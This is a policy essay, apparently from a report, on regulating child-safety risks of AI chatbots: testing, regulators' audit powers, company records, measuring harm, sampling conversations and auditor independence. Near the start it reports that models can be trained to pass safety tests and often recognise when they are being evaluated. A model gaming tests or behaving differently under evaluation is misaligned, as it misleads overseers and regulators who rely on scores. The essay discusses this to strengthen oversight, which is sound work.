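Providers may train their models to pass these tests. Huang and colleagues published their opening messages in May, and the two models that now do best on them came out in September. Both also did best on the longer conversations, which the researchers kept secret, so they probably didn't just memorise the answers. But the secret conversations come from the same source and use the same requirements. A provider could train for those nine habits and neglect others that nobody measures. The model would still improve, but by less than its score suggests.

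Models also often recognise that they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, an article from the AI policy think tank IAPS, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time when AISI tested it.

### What a pass would prove

How much a passed test proves under a prescriptive rule depends on what the rule requires. If ordinary software displays a reminder after three hours, a few successful runs on each type of account are strong evidence that the reminder works. A rule that requires a crisis referral when someone discloses suicidal thoughts is also fairly easy to test. All 17 chatbots in the study by Nepal and colleagues gave a referral, at least when the disclosure was explicit and in English. This result doesn't show that they handled the rest of the conversation well, which the rule doesn't require.

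Test conversations are better at catching violations of a ban on chatbot behaviour than at certifying compliance. If a chatbot never flatters a child during testing, that shows only that flattery is probably rarer than some rate in the situations tested. New York makes it unlawful to provide the banned features at all, so a provider with 30,000 test conversations without a violation might still be in breach, and one clear failure could be evidence against it. A legislature that wanted passing a test to count as compliance would have to set a maximum failure rate and specify the scenarios and the grader.

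Under a duty to act reasonably, passing a test helps the provider only if the test covered the risks it should have foreseen. Suppose the homework helper's provider tests 30,000 single messages about suicide and finds no failures. That is good evidence that the provider took care over suicide, but not that it took reasonable steps against a child's growing dependence. For that, a regulator would want to see test conversations that last for months, or an explanation of why the provider didn't run any.

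A failed test doesn't prove a breach of the duty either, since even a careful provider will have some failures. But it does alert the provider to the problem, which makes inaction much harder to defend. Comparisons between models can also show what is achievable. If a competitor's chatbot fails half as many checks, a regulator can argue that a safer design was available, and the provider will have to explain why it wasn't practicable. The provider might have a good answer, such as that the competitor's chatbot is so guarded that people in distress stop talking to it. Settling that argument takes evidence from real users as well as test conversations, and most of that evidence is in the provider's own records.

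## Audit powers, company records and evidence of harm

Anyone can open an account and test a chatbot, but only the provider can see how it replies to other users. To judge whether the provider took reasonable care, a regulator therefore needs the legal power to demand the company's risk assessments, test results and complaints.

### Who can demand what

In Britain, Ofcom can send a company an information notice, which requires it to answer questions or hand over documents. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can also make a company run a test while officials watch remotely. If Ofcom suspects a breach or a risk of one, it can order a report from a "skilled person", an outside expert whom the company pays but Ofcom can choose. Ofcom can also send auditors to the company's premises.

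Ofcom's *Online Safety Industry Bulletin* (2026) explains that most companies have to send Ofcom their risk assessments only if it formally asks, and that it planned to ask a selected group in April. Once Ofcom has added them to a register, some of the largest services will have to send theirs without being asked.

Ignoring Ofcom's information requests has been fairly cheap so far. Ofcom fined a pornography company, 8579 LLC, £1.35 million for failing to check ages, but only £50,000 for not responding to an information request, plus £250 a day for up to 60 days, which makes £65,000 at most. The Act allows much larger fines, and even criminal prosecution, but a company whose records would prove a serious breach might still choose not to respond.

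In January 2026 Ofcom opened investigations into X, over Grok, and into Novi, which runs the generative AI service Joi.com. According to Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms* (2026), Ofcom is examining whether X assessed the risks before introducing or changing Grok, and whether Novi kept the required written record of whether children were likely to use its service. An investigator can answer such questions from company records, without having to prove harm.

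Australia's eSafety Commissioner will have more ways to investigate a company. The September draft of the Australian Government bill let the Commissioner order a transparency report on almost any aspect of safety, including the provider's performance on benchmarks the Commissioner names, so a chatbot company might have to report its results on a test it would not have chosen. The Commissioner could publish the report, and could separately summon staff and question them under oath.

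The draft also allowed "sock puppet identities", meaning false identities for testing a service. For example, the Commissioner could pose as a 13-year-old and talk to a homework helper from September to February to test for growing dependence, even if the provider's terms prohibited false names. Approved university researchers could also use false identities, but the draft expressly allowed only the Commissioner to generate material with AI. Because every chatbot reply is AI-generated material, a cautious university might stop its researchers from testing chatbots until somebody clarifies the rule.

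A separate scheme would give approved researchers access to company data. The draft left the kinds of data to be defined in later rules, so the scheme could be generous or nearly useless.

The Australian Government bill still contained versions of all these powers when a Senate committee examined it in November, but they don't take effect for another year. The Commissioner has already used older powers on AI companies. In October 2025 the Commissioner sent legal notices requiring the makers of four companion chatbots (Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI) to explain how they protected children.

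The EU's Digital Services Act relies more on private auditors. Once the European Commission has designated a platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly EU users as very large, the company must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to receive this status. Its new duties start in January 2027, and the first audit will probably not appear until 2028.

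The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, so it is unclear how much of the service the auditor will examine. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note that its 159.1 million EU search users are only some of its users, and that ordinary chats don't necessarily involve a web search. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. If the Commission disagrees, an auditor could check how ChatGPT chooses sources on vaccines without examining how it responds to a widower who talks to it every night.

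The designation also gives researchers vetted by regulators the right to request internal data about risks to minors or mental health, among other things. Other researchers can request whatever is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. Public data is useful on a social network, but much less so on ChatGPT, where nearly every conversation is private.

California's SB 1119 will require audits later and less often. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), an operator that admits children needs its first child safety audit by 1 January 2029, or before launch if it launches a chatbot after that date. It then needs one every two years, and an extra one before any substantial change if it concludes in its own assessment that the change will increase the risk to children. The operator normally submits only a summary to the attorney general, who can demand the full report "for cause".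 The public gets a "high-level" summary.

Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from the audits until 2032. An analysis by the California Legislature cites an estimate of more than 100 companion apps in use worldwide, most of which probably earn less than $500 million a year. According to the California State Assembly, the American Innovators Network complained that the bill would impose disproportionate costs on start-ups. An audit could cost a tiny company more than it earns, but the exemption removes outside scrutiny from the companies least likely to have their own safety team.

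| | Who checks | What they can demand | Which chatbots | Use on AI companies so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Ofcom, or an expert it chooses | Documents, live tests, audits on the premises | Those within the Online Safety Act | Investigations of X and Novi |
| Australia | eSafety Commissioner and approved researchers | Documents, benchmark results, data; tests under false identities | AI chatbots generally, with some small companies exempt | Notices to four companion companies, under older powers |
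| EU | An auditor the company hires, the Commission, vetted researchers | Yearly audit, internal data | ChatGPT, or at least its search function | No audits yet |
| California | An auditor the company hires | Audit every two years | Companion chatbots open to children, from large companies until 2032 | No audits yet |

### What a useful file contains

Suppose the homework helper's provider wants to let the chatbot remember earlier conversations. Its file might contain these entries.

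| Date | Entry |
|---|---|
| 10 January | Risk assessment: with memory, a tutor could become a young child's confidant |
| 20 January | Options: no memory, memory for schoolwork and safety only, or full memory. The team rejects full memory for under-16s and records why |
| 12 February | Tests on the version due for release: it encourages simulated children to rely on it in 8% of conversations, up from 3% in the old version. The release is off |
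| 5 March | Retest after changes: 3%. A named manager approves the release |
| 9 April | Incident log: a mother reports that her daughter now confides only in the chatbot. A member of staff replies in five hours, and the team fixes the cause in 15 days |

The entry for 12 February is the most persuasive, because the provider found a problem and gave up its planned release date. The dates show what the provider knew at the time, and the rejected options show whether it had a safer design available.

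California's SB 1119 requires some of this. An operator's risk assessment must summarise its test results for each kind of harm and cite the public benchmarks it consulted. An operator that used only public benchmarks must justify running no other tests, which should make it harder to rely on a benchmark that developers have trained their models to do well on. The operator must keep the documents an auditor needs for as long as the chatbot is in use, plus five years.

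An honest record can also be used against the company that keeps it. If the team had written "full memory is risky, but it will raise subscriptions" and released it anyway, a grieving family's lawyer would show that sentence to a jury. Company lawyers may therefore advise engineers to write less down. The best answer is to make the record compulsory and treat gaps as breaches, so that leaving things out is also risky. The Australian draft went further and did not let people withhold answers or documents from the Commissioner on the grounds that they might incriminate themselves, although it largely prevented the use of that material against individual employees.

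### When the file is only paper

A company can produce all of these documents without changing any decisions. For example, it might copy last year's assessment, rate each risk "medium", and list safeguards that already existed. The assessment may also come too late to change much. Snap's first assessment for My AI, for example, was dated three days before the launch.

An auditor can compare the dates in the file with the company's release records and internal messages. If engineers had finished the feature before anyone listed the options, the list probably had no effect on the design. The auditor can also ask the engineers, without their managers present, to name something they changed because of the assessment. An assessment that stays the same through three new models is another warning sign. Ofcom expects companies to review their assessments against new evidence at least once a year,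 and to do a further assessment before any significant change.

Incident logs need a check from outside, because an auditor who only reads the log will never find what the company left out. Suppose the log contains 80 serious incidents. The auditor collects 50 from other sources, such as complaints to the regulator, and finds only 20 of them in the log. The log has caught 40% of the incidents the auditor knows about. If it caught the same share of all the others, the true total is about 200:

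80 × 50 / 20 = 200

Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. It assumes that the two sources are independent, but a parent angry enough to write to a regulator has probably complained to the company too. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

### Why harm is hard to count

Ideally, a regulator would go beyond reviewing company records and check whether fewer people came to harm. Suppose a chatbot has a million teenage users, of whom 50 would die by suicide in a year anyway, and a bad design raises that number to 55. The yearly total would often vary by chance between 36 and 64, so nobody would notice five extra deaths. Even if the regulator knew the normal rate exactly, it would need about 16 years of data to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, and the provider would have replaced the model many times by then.

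The calculation also assumes that someone counts every relevant death. Fraser and colleagues point out that coroners and clinicians rarely record whether a person had been using AI, so the known cases probably understate the problem. Better recording would make the trend look worse than it is. If coroners noted chatbot use in 30% of relevant deaths instead of 10%, the official figure would triple without any chatbot becoming more dangerous.

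In Britain, Ofcom can use its powers to obtain information from a company for a coroner who is investigating a child's death. This helps only if the coroner thinks to ask, the Online Safety Act covers the service, and the records still exist. To preserve such records, California's SB 1119 requires an operator to keep the relevant conversations for at least three years if it knows of a child's death or serious self-harm linked to its chatbot.

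Less severe harms are common enough to count, but comparing heavy users with light users can mislead because the two groups often differ before they first open the app. A provider could make a fairer comparison by giving a new safeguard to a random half of its users a month before the rest. Companies already release features in stages, so this would take little extra work. It would be wrong to delay a safeguard known to work, but few safeguards have such strong evidence. The provider should still assess the risks first. Ofcom has told six large platforms to end "product testing on children", meaning the release of significant updates without that assessment.

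### Early and late indicators

Data on injuries and deaths measure harm directly, but they arrive late and in small numbers. Regulators therefore have to rely heavily on early indicators, such as how often a chatbot fails a test or how many conversations the provider escalates to a human reviewer. These figures arrive within days and in large numbers, but they measure harm only indirectly. A company can distort both the early indicators and the data on injuries and deaths.

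| Indicator | How to improve the figure without improving safety | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Test failures (early) | Train the model for the test | Use secret scenarios and change them often |
| Escalations (early) | Raise the threshold for an alarm | Read some conversations that raised no alarm |
| Response time (early) | Close each complaint with a form letter | Time how long the problem takes to stop |
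| Injuries (late) | Hide the complaint form, or ban users who mention self-harm | Compare with complaints to regulators and hospital data |
| Deaths (late) | Settle privately and record the death as unrelated | Compare with coroners' findings |

Banning distressed users is the worst of these tricks, because it improves one company's figures by sending vulnerable people to another company's chatbot.

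Some figures are hard to interpret even when the company reports them honestly. From July 2027, California's SB 243 will require operators to report how many times they referred users to a crisis service. A rise could mean that more users are in distress, that the chatbot has become better at detecting distress, or that it now mistakes phrases like "dead tired" for signs of distress. The state would also need to know the detection error rates to distinguish between these explanations.

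### Reading conversations without exposing users

The best evidence about a chatbot is what it writes to real people. Many of them have told it things they have told nobody else, and few expected an auditor to read their conversations. OpenAI's staff already read some of the most disturbing chats, but that doesn't justify opening the rest to every official.

Sampling limits how many people's private conversations an auditor reads. Suppose a provider handles a million conversations in a week and its detector flags 10,000. An auditor could read 300 of the flagged conversations and 3,000 of the others, about a third of 1% of the total. The auditor would learn from the flagged conversations how many alarms are false, but could find what the detector missed only by reading the others. If three of those 3,000 show someone in danger, the detector probably missed about 1,000 such conversations that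 week. Because this estimate is based on only three cases, the real number could be anywhere from 200 to 2,900.

Removing names from the sample protects privacy less than people expect, because a neighbour could easily recognise a girl who describes her village school and her father's illness. A model grader could read a larger sample inside the provider's own systems and pass on only the doubtful cases, so people would have to read fewer conversations.

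Aggregate reports expose almost no individual users if the company leaves out very small groups. A regulator could ask what share of 13-year-olds talk to the chatbot every night for a month, without reading any of their messages. OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal intent is one such report. But OpenAI chose the definition and ran the detector, so an outsider would still have to check a sample before relying on the number.

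Secure access lets an auditor read conversations on the provider's system without taking them away. SB 1119 allows operators to require it and to restrict copying and note-taking. These limits protect users, but an operator can also use them to make it hard for an auditor to prove what they saw. A sealed copy of everything the auditor read, which only the regulator could open, would solve most of that problem.

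Deleting conversations quickly creates a similar conflict, because it protects users from leaks but also shields the provider from auditors. The provider could instead delete most conversations and keep a small random sample in secure storage for a year, as long as it told users.

Johnson and Ambrose call the enforcement power in the Australian bill "unchecked". That description is too strong for transparency reports, because the draft required the Commissioner to give reasons, let companies challenge a notice before a tribunal, and kept personal information out of anything published. The criticism is fairer for the general power to demand documents, because the draft added no such right of challenge there. A rule that officials may read conversations only when counts and samples aren't enough to answer the question would protect users better than either side's position.

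### When the company pays the auditor

The Digital Services Act bars auditors who have recently sold the company other services related to the matters being audited, stops a firm from auditing the same company for more than ten consecutive years, and forbids fees that depend on the result. But the company still chooses its auditor, so an auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

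California will have a public register of AI auditors under a law that Governor Newsom signed in September. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not audit a company if a financial or other interest in it would impair their objectivity. An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit, but legislators weakened this rule, and the final version only bars them from seeking or accepting a job there during the audit.

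The state has until 1 January 2029 to open the register, which is also the deadline for the first chatbot audits. SB 1119 had its own detailed rules on independence, but only in a version of the audit section that applies if the register law does not take effect. If the register opens at the last moment, companies could get their first audits from auditors not yet bound by any of the detailed rules, although SB 1119 would still require an "independent third-party auditor".

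Even independent auditors need standards to measure against. Citizen Portal reports that the California Chamber of Commerce called the register "premature" because AI auditing lacks objective standards. A supporter replied that business depends on audited financial statements and that registered auditors could give the public the same confidence in AI. The comparison is optimistic, since accountants have agreed on rules for counting revenue, while clinicians often disagree about whether a single reply was harmful. A second new law, SB 813, may help. CIO Dive reports that Newsom signed it too, and a July analysis by the California State Assembly describes a state commission that would write standards for AI auditors.

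A company can pay for an audit without choosing who does it. In 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues published an experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Some factories hired their own auditors, as usual, and these auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the real figures were higher. For other factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had someone else repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most.

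Ofcom could already do part of this by choosing the skilled person itself. California and the EU could collect a fee from each provider and assign the auditors. Repeating the measurements would be harder for chatbots than for chimney emissions, because people's grades of a conversation vary more than instrument readings.
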